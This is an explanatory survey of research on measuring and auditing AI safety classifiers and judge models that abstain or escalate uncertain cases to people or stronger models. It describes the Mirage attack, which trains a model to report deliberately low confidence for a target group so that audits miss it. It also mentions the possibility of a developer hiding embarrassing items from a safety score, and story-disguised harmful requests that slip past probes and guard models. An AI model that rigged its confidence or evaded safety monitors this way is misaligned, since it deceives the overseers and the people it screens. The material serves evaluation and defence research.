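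Suppose the first model is wrong and predicts 80% accuracy on Greek. Its predictions alone would give an overall accuracy of 89%. On the 100 answered Greek outputs, it predicted 80 correct verdicts, but there were only 70. Multiplying the shortfall of 10 by the weight of 4 gives 40, and subtracting this from the predicted number of correct verdicts brings the estimate back to 85%.

If the first model is right, there is no shortfall to correct, so errors in the second model's weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call the estimator "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either model is correct.

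Choe and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 2,000 points in a square, divided into two classes by a straight line. They flipped 15% of the labels at random. Two classifiers, A and B, each abstained near their own dividing line.

| | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Selective accuracy makes the 12-point gap look like 5 points. B's figures imply that it was right on only about 63% of the points where it abstained. A gained nothing by abstaining, probably because nearly all of its errors came from the flipped labels, which were spread evenly over the square.

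The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times and checked how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true gap between A and B. With flexible models, the doubly robust interval missed it 5% of the time, as intended. Intervals based only on the predicted scores missed it in 64% to 91% of runs. With simple linear models, which could not represent either the scores or the pattern of abstention, even the doubly robust interval missed every time. The method needs a good model of either the scores or the abstentions, which may be hard to build for text that attackers wrote to confuse a classifier.

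### When a classifier always abstains

If a classifier always abstains on certain inputs, no statistical method can recover its score on them. Suppose the judge in the example had answered all 600 English outputs, with 570 right, and none of the Greek ones. Its counterfactual accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. An evaluator could use the English results to predict the Greek ones, but would have no data to test the prediction.

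This is a serious obstacle because most abstention rules are fixed thresholds. An item whose score falls inside the abstention band gets no verdict, however often the operator submits it. Judges that refuse sensitive items can be just as consistent. Technical gaps can also recur. When the dental researchers reran the missing items on their local judges with output randomness turned off, the same scores were missing again.

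The test with two thresholds on one image classifier violated the positivity condition in this way, but the method's 95% interval for the difference in counterfactual scores, −0.005 to 0.018, still included the true value of zero. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, since both versions abstained on similar images and had similar hidden scores.

As a remedy, they propose an audit policy that would require a vendor to reveal the hidden verdict on an agreed minimum share of the items on which its classifier abstains. The evaluator could then see how the classifier performs where it usually gives no answer, without the vendor having to hand over the model.

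They argue that this should be compulsory because abstention can shift blame. They cite a 2022 investigation by the US road-safety regulator into Tesla's Autopilot, which found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. If the company's safety figures exclude the moments after a handover, they look better than they should. A safety classifier's figures could be inflated in the same way if it abstains just before a harmful output gets through.

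### A measure that rewards hiding errors

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, instead give a classifier credit for abstaining when it would have been wrong, because abstaining was then the right decision. Their "classification quality", Q, is the share of items on which the classifier either gives a right verdict or withholds a wrong one.

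On the 1,000 outputs, 825 definite verdicts were right. The table shows how the two measures depend on the 120 withheld verdicts.

| Withheld verdicts that were right | Counterfactual accuracy | Q |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| 60 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 0 | 82.5% | 94.5% |

The two always add up to 177%, because each withheld verdict raises exactly one of them, so an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other.

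Counterfactual accuracy and Q can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. In an example from Choe and colleagues, two classifiers each face 100 items and get 50 right without abstaining. On the other 50, the first classifier's underlying accuracy is 80% and the second's is 60%, and both abstain on 40. The first has higher counterfactual accuracy (90% against 80%), but the second has higher Q (72% against 66%) because more of the answers it withheld were wrong.

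Condessa and colleagues designed Q partly to deal with excessive abstention. A classifier that withholds all its wrong verdicts has a selective accuracy of 100%, even if it also withholds hundreds of correct ones. Q falls with each correct verdict the classifier withholds. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) explains that a classifier with a Q of 90% makes as many correct decisions as one that never abstains and is 90% accurate.

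That interpretation includes a judgement about how bad a review is compared with an error. Suppose the classifier would have passed all 120 of the undecided outputs, of which 90 are harmless. It would be 91.5% accurate without abstention, but its Q with abstention is only 85.5%, because it withheld 90 right verdicts to avoid 30 wrong ones. For a given set of underlying verdicts, withholding more of them raises Q only if more than half of the additional ones are wrong, which amounts to treating a review as half as bad as an error. If missing a harmful output is far worse than a review, some abstentions that the operator should welcome will lower Q.

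A third measure from the same paper, rejection quality, does not set this trade-off in advance. It is the ratio of wrong to right verdicts among withheld items, divided by the same ratio among all items. Here that is 30/90 divided by 85/915, or about 3.6. Errors are therefore more common among the withheld verdicts than overall, even though most of the withheld verdicts were right.

Q and rejection quality suit an operator who has reliable reviewers for every unknown and wants to know whether the classifier sends them the right items. The counterfactual score suits an operator who may have to use the hidden verdicts, for instance when reviewers are unavailable, or a researcher comparing how well models recognize harmful content.

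### Auditing a random sample of unknowns

The most practical way to find out what abstentions hide is to examine a random sample of them. A person labels each sampled item, and the software recovers the hidden verdict. For a classifier with a harm score, that verdict depends only on which side of the ordinary cut-off the score falls, so recovering it takes no extra work. If a judge model replied "unsure", an evaluator can ask it again with a prompt that allows only "flag" or "pass", although the new prompt may influence the answer. A judge that refuses has no hidden verdict, but the labels still show how many of the refused items were harmful.

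To estimate the share of hidden verdicts that are wrong to within d, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the true share, which the auditor doesn't know. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest sample the auditor could need, which is 97 items when d is 10 percentage points.

If unknowns are 12% of all outputs, a 10-point margin on the error rate among them adds 1.2 points of uncertainty to the overall error rate. The number of audits needed for a one-point margin on the overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often the classifier abstains.

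| Share of outputs left unknown | Audits needed |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 25 |
| 12% | 139 |
| 30% | 865 |
| 50% | 2,401 |

These figures assume a large stream of outputs. If there are only 120 unknowns in total, 65 audits are enough for the same margin.

Suppose an auditor checks 139 unknowns from a large stream with the same proportions as the worked example and finds that 35 of the hidden verdicts were wrong. The estimated error rate without abstention is 5.5% + 12% × 35/139, or 8.5%, with a range of about 7.7% to 9.4%. Before the audit, the range was 5.5% to 17.5%. The new range treats the 5.5% as exact, so the real uncertainty is slightly larger.

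Estimating misses takes more work. An auditor needs 97 harmful unknowns to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of them the classifier would have passed. If a quarter of the unknowns are harmful, the auditor has to check about 388 unknowns to find that many. The sample must also be random, because items that users complained about or that reviewers reached first may be much worse or much easier than the rest.

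Routine audits can also satisfy the positivity condition. If the software records a forced verdict for a random 5% of abstentions, every kind of item has some chance of an answer, and each recorded verdict represents 20 abstentions. The product doesn't need to act on these verdicts, so the audit doesn't expose users to extra risk.

### Groups that abstention leaves worse off

An average over all items can conceal a group for which abstention lowers accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five data sets, including 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. They chose data sets on which classifiers learn misleading shortcuts. For example, toxicity in the comments correlates with mentions of Christianity, so a classifier may judge a comment partly by its subject. They divided each data set into groups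 by true label and misleading feature, then tracked each group's accuracy as the classifier abstained more.

Average accuracy rose on all five. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did much less well:

- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the toxic comments and two other data sets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
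- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

The last result occurs when a classifier is wrong about a group more often than it is right. Jones and colleagues give each verdict a margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the verdicts with margins near zero and leaves the confident ones, both right and wrong. In a group with accuracy below 50%, more of those confident verdicts may be wrong than right. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions of margins, abstaining more raises accuracy on the remaining verdicts if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below.

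For example, suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is 80% accurate on one group and 40% on the other. If it abstains whenever confidence is below 1, accuracy rises to 93% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same number of right and wrong verdicts but chose which ones to keep without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Abstention therefore helped most on the groups where the classifier was already accurate.

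Training can reduce the problem. The researchers used group DRO, which minimizes the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on two data sets. The method requires group labels for the training data, and developers often don't have them.

These classifiers were small and predate the current generation of language models, so the figures may not carry over to modern judges. But the toxicity task is close to what safety classifiers do, and an operator can easily check for the problem by calculating coverage and selective risk separately for each language, dialect or topic.

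### Deliberate abstention

A company could also make a classifier abstain on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review. Many give up during the review, and a regulator who counts only rejections would not detect the problem.

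The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. The company picks a target group and trains the model normally on everyone else. For the target group, it trains the model to give the correct label a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of labels and ε is a small number. With two labels and ε at 0.2, this probability is 60%. The correct label is still the most likely one, so accuracy doesn't change, but the model's confidence is too low to pass a strict threshold.

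In a test on loan data, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted loans for home improvements, a group that made up 2.2% of the data. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% afterwards. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even if they examined this group separately and could see the hidden verdicts.

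A calibration audit can find the problem, because the model is right about 94% of the time on people for whom it reports about 60% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure calibration error on a reference data set, and that the company use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the confidence scores come from the model it actually runs. This cryptographic method proves that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, here the model's parameters.

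The proof can be slow. It took 0.42 seconds per item for the small loan model but would take an estimated 333 seconds per item for a model that predicts age from photographs, or nearly four days for 1,000 photographs. The reference data must also include enough people from the target group. In the researchers' tests, the attack became harder to detect as they removed more of that group from the data.

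Calibration error doesn't prove intent either, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. This would be a particular problem with safety classifiers, because the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested had average errors of 11% to 28% without any attack. The attack on the loan model raised its overall calibration error from 0.9% to 2.9%. An auditor of a guard model would have to check the direction of the error in each group separately. The guards tested were mostly overconfident, so a single group with confidence far below accuracy would be suspicious.

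A developer could use the same technique to keep embarrassing items out of a published safety score, though Rabanser and colleagues did not test safety classifiers. Outsiders may also be able to force abstentions. The paper cites work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which attackers tampered with training data so that many inputs triggered a costly fallback to human review.

### Confident errors

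An audit of unknowns misses every item on which a judge is confident and wrong, because the judge gives those items a definite verdict. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that a wrong definite label gives the system no signal to send the case to a doctor. The two models in that study whose marks were closest to the doctors' never abstained, so an audit of unknowns would have caught none of their errors.

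Full coverage can even hide a judge's failure to distinguish between replies. In the dental study, Granite-4.2-30B gave every reply the same safety score, 1.0, in one of six test conditions. The replies may all have deserved that score, but full coverage is not evidence that they did.

Confident errors are a particular danger when researchers test new attacks or defences, because these can produce replies unlike anything in the judge's training data. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers test language models for safety, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used judges on 5,269,564 replies from ten kinds of attack on 25 models. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench safety test, and the other came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a stricter definition of a successful attack. Both had to give a definite verdict on every reply.

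As expected, the stricter judge consistently reported lower success rates, but the gap varied widely, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Because the gap was uneven, the choice of judge can change which attack or model appears worse.

Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so the 25% measures disagreement, not error. It still implies errors if both judges are supposed to measure the same thing. Suppose one judge marks 60% of replies as successful attacks and the other marks 35%. They must disagree on at least a quarter of the replies, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has an error rate of 12.5% or more. Neither judge's output would show which replies it had misjudged.

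A smaller case in the same paper does include human labels. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed published results for two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference. (Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures from a graph.) Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, not a significant difference. The judge had underestimated both models' rates of safe responses, Claude's by more than twice as much as o1's.

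Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Some attacks try hundreds of prompts for each harmful request and count as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 63%. The attack would appear to work on most requests even if the model never produced anything harmful.

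Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 verdicts by hand for each new attack or defence. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a large bias, but too small to show that a judge treats two attacks equally, since a difference of several percentage points could easily be due to chance. For example, if 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 20%.

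A random check of 100 passed outputs is also too small to find rare misses reliably. In the worked example, 10 of the 775 passed outputs were harmful. In a large stream with the same proportions, a check of 100 would find no misses 27% of the time. An operator would need to check about 230 passed outputs to be 95% sure of finding at least one miss.

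## Sending unknown cases to a second model or a person

Many products send unknown cases to a person or a stronger model for the final decision. The classifier's scores then describe only part of the system. How well the whole system works also depends on how many cases the second stage can handle and how often it gets them wrong. A second stage that makes the same mistakes as the first adds cost and delay but little safety.

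### Scoring the whole system

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the classifier passes 10 of the 100 harmful outputs and leaves another 30 undecided, along with 90 harmless ones. Suppose reviewers decide all 120 unknowns and catch 80% of the harmful ones, or 24 of the 30. They pass the other six, so the whole system misses 16 harmful outputs, including the 10 the classifier passed.

If the reviewers have time for only half of the unknowns, chosen at random, they see about 15 harmful outputs and catch 12. If the system lets the other half through, it misses 28 harmful outputs: 10 that the classifier missed, three that the reviewers missed and 15 that nobody reviewed.

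The table also includes false alarms, assuming reviewers wrongly flag 10% of harmless outputs. The last column uses the earlier penalties of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a review.

| What happens to the 120 unknowns | Misses | False alarms | Total penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All pass | 40 | 45 | 445 |
| Reviewers decide half, the rest pass | 28 | 49.5 | 341.5 |
| Reviewers decide all | 16 | 54 | 238 |
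| The system blocks all | 10 | 135 | 235 |
| Perfect reviewers decide all | 10 | 45 | 169 |

With these reviewers, blocking every unknown has a slightly lower penalty than reviewing them all. Chow's rule recommended review for any item with a probability of harm between 0.02 and 0.8, but it assumed that reviewers are always right. With fallible reviewers, the expected penalty for reviewing an item with probability of harm p is:

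0.2 + p × 20% × 10 + (1 − p) × 10% × 1 = 0.3 + 1.9p

Review is now the best choice only when p is between about 0.04 and 0.24. A quarter of the unknowns are harmful, so as a group they fall just above that range. An operator who sets thresholds as if reviewers were perfect would send reviewers many items that would be better to block.

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) accounts for human error when training the classifier. Its method includes the person's mistakes in the system's loss and can limit the share of items sent to the person. The training data must contain both the person's answer and the correct label for each item, and many moderation data sets do not have both.

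### How often reviewers are wrong on hard cases

Reviewers may do worse on escalated items than on ordinary ones. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, people agreed with each other less often on items the judges left undecided. A catch rate measured on ordinary content could therefore overstate how much reviewers would catch in a queue of unknowns.

People can also make systematic mistakes. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) studied wildlife photographs from the Serengeti, where people had mislabelled about 16,000 of 150,000 images. Most of the mislabelled images contained animals. A model trained to account for these mistakes when deciding which images to leave to a person deferred 1,297 images, slightly more than half of them empty. The classifier was 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and would have been only 57.7% accurate on the deferred ones. The best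 items to escalate are those on which the person is likely to do better than the classifier, which aren't always those where the classifier is least confident.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians who diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease with help from an AI system. The system made 135 predictions, and its accuracy averaged 10% on 28 of them. For some participants, the system withheld those 28 predictions. This reduced the overall harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, the equivalent of misses in safety screening.

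Neither study involved content moderators, so they don't show what catch rate to expect in moderation. An operator can measure that rate by mixing items with known labels into the review queue, as the firearms laboratory described earlier does with its examiners.

### Measures that include review capacity

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced measures for a classifier and a moderator working together when the moderator can review only a fixed share of comments. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed items on which the classifier would have been wrong. If α is the share of all items that the moderator reviews, then:

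accuracy of the combined system = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency

If the classifier in the example passes its unknowns without review, its accuracy is 91.5%. Reviewing all 120 unknowns uses a capacity of 12%. The classifier would have been wrong on 30 of them, so the review efficiency is 25%. The combined accuracy is 91.5% + 12% × 25% = 94.5%.

The formula assumes the moderator is always right. The fallible reviewers in the example would correct 24 errors and introduce nine, so combined accuracy would be only 93%. Sending items to these reviewers lowers accuracy if the classifier would have been wrong on fewer than about 11% of them.

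When reviewers can check only some of the unknowns, which ones they check matters as much as how many. If the 60 they check include 24 of the 30 harmful ones, rather than the 15 expected from random selection, the system misses about 21 harmful outputs instead of 28.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice at the time, with sending those whose scores were closest to 0.5. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites. They varied the share of comments the moderator could review from 0.1% to 20%.

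Choosing comments for review by uncertainty consistently gave the combined system a higher AUC than choosing the most toxic-looking ones. On Wikipedia comments, switching to this strategy helped more than any change of model. At high review capacities, however, reviewing the most toxic-looking comments found more errors per review, because the classifiers produced more false positives than false negatives. This happened at a lower capacity on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer.

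Kivlichan and colleagues preferred AUC to accuracy because only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic. The moderator in all these tests was simulated and never made a mistake. The researchers left tests with real moderators to future work.

### Learning when to escalate

An operator can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of escalating everything below a confidence threshold. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model chose between "yes", "no" and two kinds of "inconclusive". A small statistical model then used the language model's token probabilities, stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. Verdicts with a low estimate went to a person.

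The two inconclusive answers separate problems that the middle labels discussed earlier can mix. One means there isn't enough evidence, for example because a video has no transcript, and the item goes to a senior reviewer. The other means the policy doesn't cover the case and needs to change.

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, estimated the cost of an error from the customers lost to it and the cost of a review from the reviewer's time. By their estimate, a review costs about 64% as much as an error. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on a test set of about 900 text verdicts, 150 of them wrong. The simple rule escalates a verdict when the model's two most likely answers have similar probabilities. The two rows on errors are calculated from the published F1 scores and numbers of reviews.

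| | Trust every verdict | Simple rule | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors remaining | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Remaining errors + 0.64 × reviews | 150 | 245 | 140 |

The trained model caught almost as many errors as the simple rule but needed fewer than half as many reviews. Its review efficiency was 71%, compared with 35% for the rule.

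The published costs exaggerate the saving. The formula adds the cost of every review and every remaining error, then subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches. This counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because caught errors are already excluded from the remaining errors. The last row of the table counts each cost once, in units of one error. On that basis, the trained model's cost is 43% lower than the simple rule's but only about 7% lower than the cost of trusting every verdict.

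Escalation lowers the total only if reviewers correct at least 90% of the wrong verdicts they see. If they corrected only 80%, the total would rise from 140 to about 161, which is higher than the total from trusting every verdict. The result also depends on how much an error counts relative to a review. If an error counts ten times as much, catching 105 of the 150 errors is clearly worthwhile.

On a second data set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, results varied by model. For GPT-4o-mini, the published cost fell from $37 with the simple rule to $22. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, even with the generous formula, the trained model cost $45, compared with $42 for trusting every verdict.

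### Cheap classifiers backed by costly ones

When the second stage is another model, the main purpose is often to save computing power. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested such a system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model.

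Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. They also report that the combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on some of the prompts where the probe was confident. However, these results have large uncertainty, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data.

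The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. On this measure, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as parts of a story, however, Flash missed 21% and the probe 42%. Escalation cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently passes, because the attack never reaches Flash.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a probe to look for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe can pass a conversation but cannot block one by itself. Any conversation that scores above its threshold goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the verdict.

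In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated conversations ended in a flag. If the probe acted alone at the same threshold, it would block far too much traffic.

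The system used roughly 40 times less computing power than an earlier version that ran a single large classifier on everything. Much of the saving came from the probe. In an intermediate version, a small language model did the first check and used about 77% of the system's computing power, with only a tenth of traffic reaching the second stage.

Some of the flags in the 0.05% flag rate may be correct, so it is not an error rate. The single classifier flagged slightly less, 0.038%. To look for misses, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. These numbers are too small to show which is safer, but they are consistent with the system that uses less compute being as good.

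### When both models fail on the same items

A second model helps only where it is right and the first would have been wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows how much this matters when both models must agree before the system flags an item. Suppose each model flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of items are harmful. About 15% of one model's flags are correct. If the two models' errors are independent, both flag 81% of harmful items (90% × 90%) and 0.25% of harmless ones (5% × 5%), so about 77% of their joint flags are correct.

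If the second model repeats all of the first model's false alarms, the pair still flags 5% of harmless items. Only 14% of the pair's flags are correct, slightly less than for one model alone, because the second model also dismisses some harmful items. According to the paper, two prompts to the same underlying model work as a single detector that takes longer to respond.

The same problem affects unknowns. Suppose a second model replaces the reviewers in the first example and has the same error rates when it judges independently. The classifier would have passed all 120 unknowns, so it would have been wrong on the 30 harmful ones.

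| Share of the classifier's mistakes that the second model repeats | Total misses |
|---:|---:|
| None | 16 |
| Half | 28 |
| All | 40 |

A second model that repeats half of the first model's mistakes does as much damage as leaving half of the unknown cases unreviewed. If it repeats all of them, escalation catches nothing and adds nine false alarms.

Language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. A stronger second model may therefore be more accurate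 without being much better at catching the first model's errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found shared errors among judge models, across several data sets and 73 alternative panels, so agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with specialised decision models from two companies. Escalating from one kind to the other brought only small gains, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine why. The judges may have learned the same tendencies in training, or the labels may be at fault, since human raters also disagreed with one another on some items.

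A second stage is more useful if it works from different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with a second external classifier and found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's, even though all three learned from the same kind of data. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than adding the second external classifier did. Giving uncertain judges a web search, as Badshah and colleagues did, also supplies new information, without changing the model.

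### CorrectGuard

Some companies cannot send uncertain cases to a person because privacy rules or contracts prevent staff from reading customers' text. For this situation, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a separate model, here called a checker, that receives the text and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The checker doesn't need the guard's confidence scores, so it also works with commercial guards that return only a verdict.

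The Microsoft researchers tested checkers for three guards on 13 public data sets. These covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents and emails, attempts to extract confidential information, and harmless text. For each test, they held out one data set and trained or prompted the checker using only the other 12. This simulates a guard receiving unfamiliar material after release.

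Some of the checkers were versions of GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples of right and wrong verdicts. Others were smaller language models fine-tuned for the task, or simple neural networks that take embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The table gives averages over the 13 held-out data sets. A checker's accuracy is how often it correctly labels a verdict as right or wrong, so a checker that labeled every verdict as right would have the same accuracy as the guard.

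| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Guard's miss rate | Best GPT-5.4 checker | Best fine-tuned checker | Best embedding checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 checkers helped most, especially with the weakest guard. But when there are only two possible verdicts, rejecting the guard's verdict means choosing the other one, so the checker is a second classifier that sees the first one's answer. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's greater ability. Testing GPT-5.4 on the same text without the guard's verdict would show how much.

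Faulkner and colleagues also used the checkers' scores to decide which verdicts to keep. With the best checker for each guard, AURC fell from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. An operator could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts with an observed error rate of 15% among them, or 23.8% to 36.1% with an error rate of 10%. The GPT-5.4 checkers gave no probabilities, so these results come from the less accurate fine-tuned and embedding checkers.

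This is a large improvement in ranking, but at the 15% error level the operator would keep only 375 to 520 of every 1,000 verdicts. Between 56 and 78 of those would be wrong, and another model would still have to decide the remaining 480 to 625. The error rate counts misses and false alarms equally, although these guards miss about half of the harmful items.

The risk-coverage curves pool all 13 data sets, so some of the improvement could come from differences between data sets, as in the pooled rankings of *Safety-Flag*. Faulkner and colleagues also sorted each data set's verdicts by the checker's score and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. For the fine-tuned Phi-4 checker, verdicts in the top fifth were right about 29 percentage points more often, on average, than those in the bottom fifth. The scores therefore also help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones within individual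 data sets.

The results varied widely between data sets. For Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 checker with the highest average accuracy gained 11 points on average, but it improved on the guard in only six of the 13 data sets. The three fine-tuned models also differed, and the one based on Llama 3.1 was less accurate on average than two of the three guards were on their own.

Different checkers also shared failures. The GPT-5.4 checkers did not improve results on LLMail, a collection of emails containing hidden instructions, or on OpenOrca, a set of harmless requests. The guards rarely flag harmless text, so there may have been little to correct on OpenOrca. The LLMail result is more worrying because that collection contains real attacks, and an operator who switched to another version of the checker would probably still have missed the same errors.

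The checkers' scores were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Even the best combination of guard and checker had an average calibration error of about 21 percentage points. The researchers used labelled test data to find the threshold that gave a 15% error rate, which an operator with new, unlabelled traffic could not do. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide which verdicts to send to a stronger model, but not to estimate how accurate the guard is.

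The task is harder still when privacy rules prevent even a model from reading the text. For these cases, the researchers replaced each embedding with a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros with random noise added. At an error rate of 10%, the fingerprint checker could keep 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the verdicts from each of the other two guards, and the rest would need another decision.
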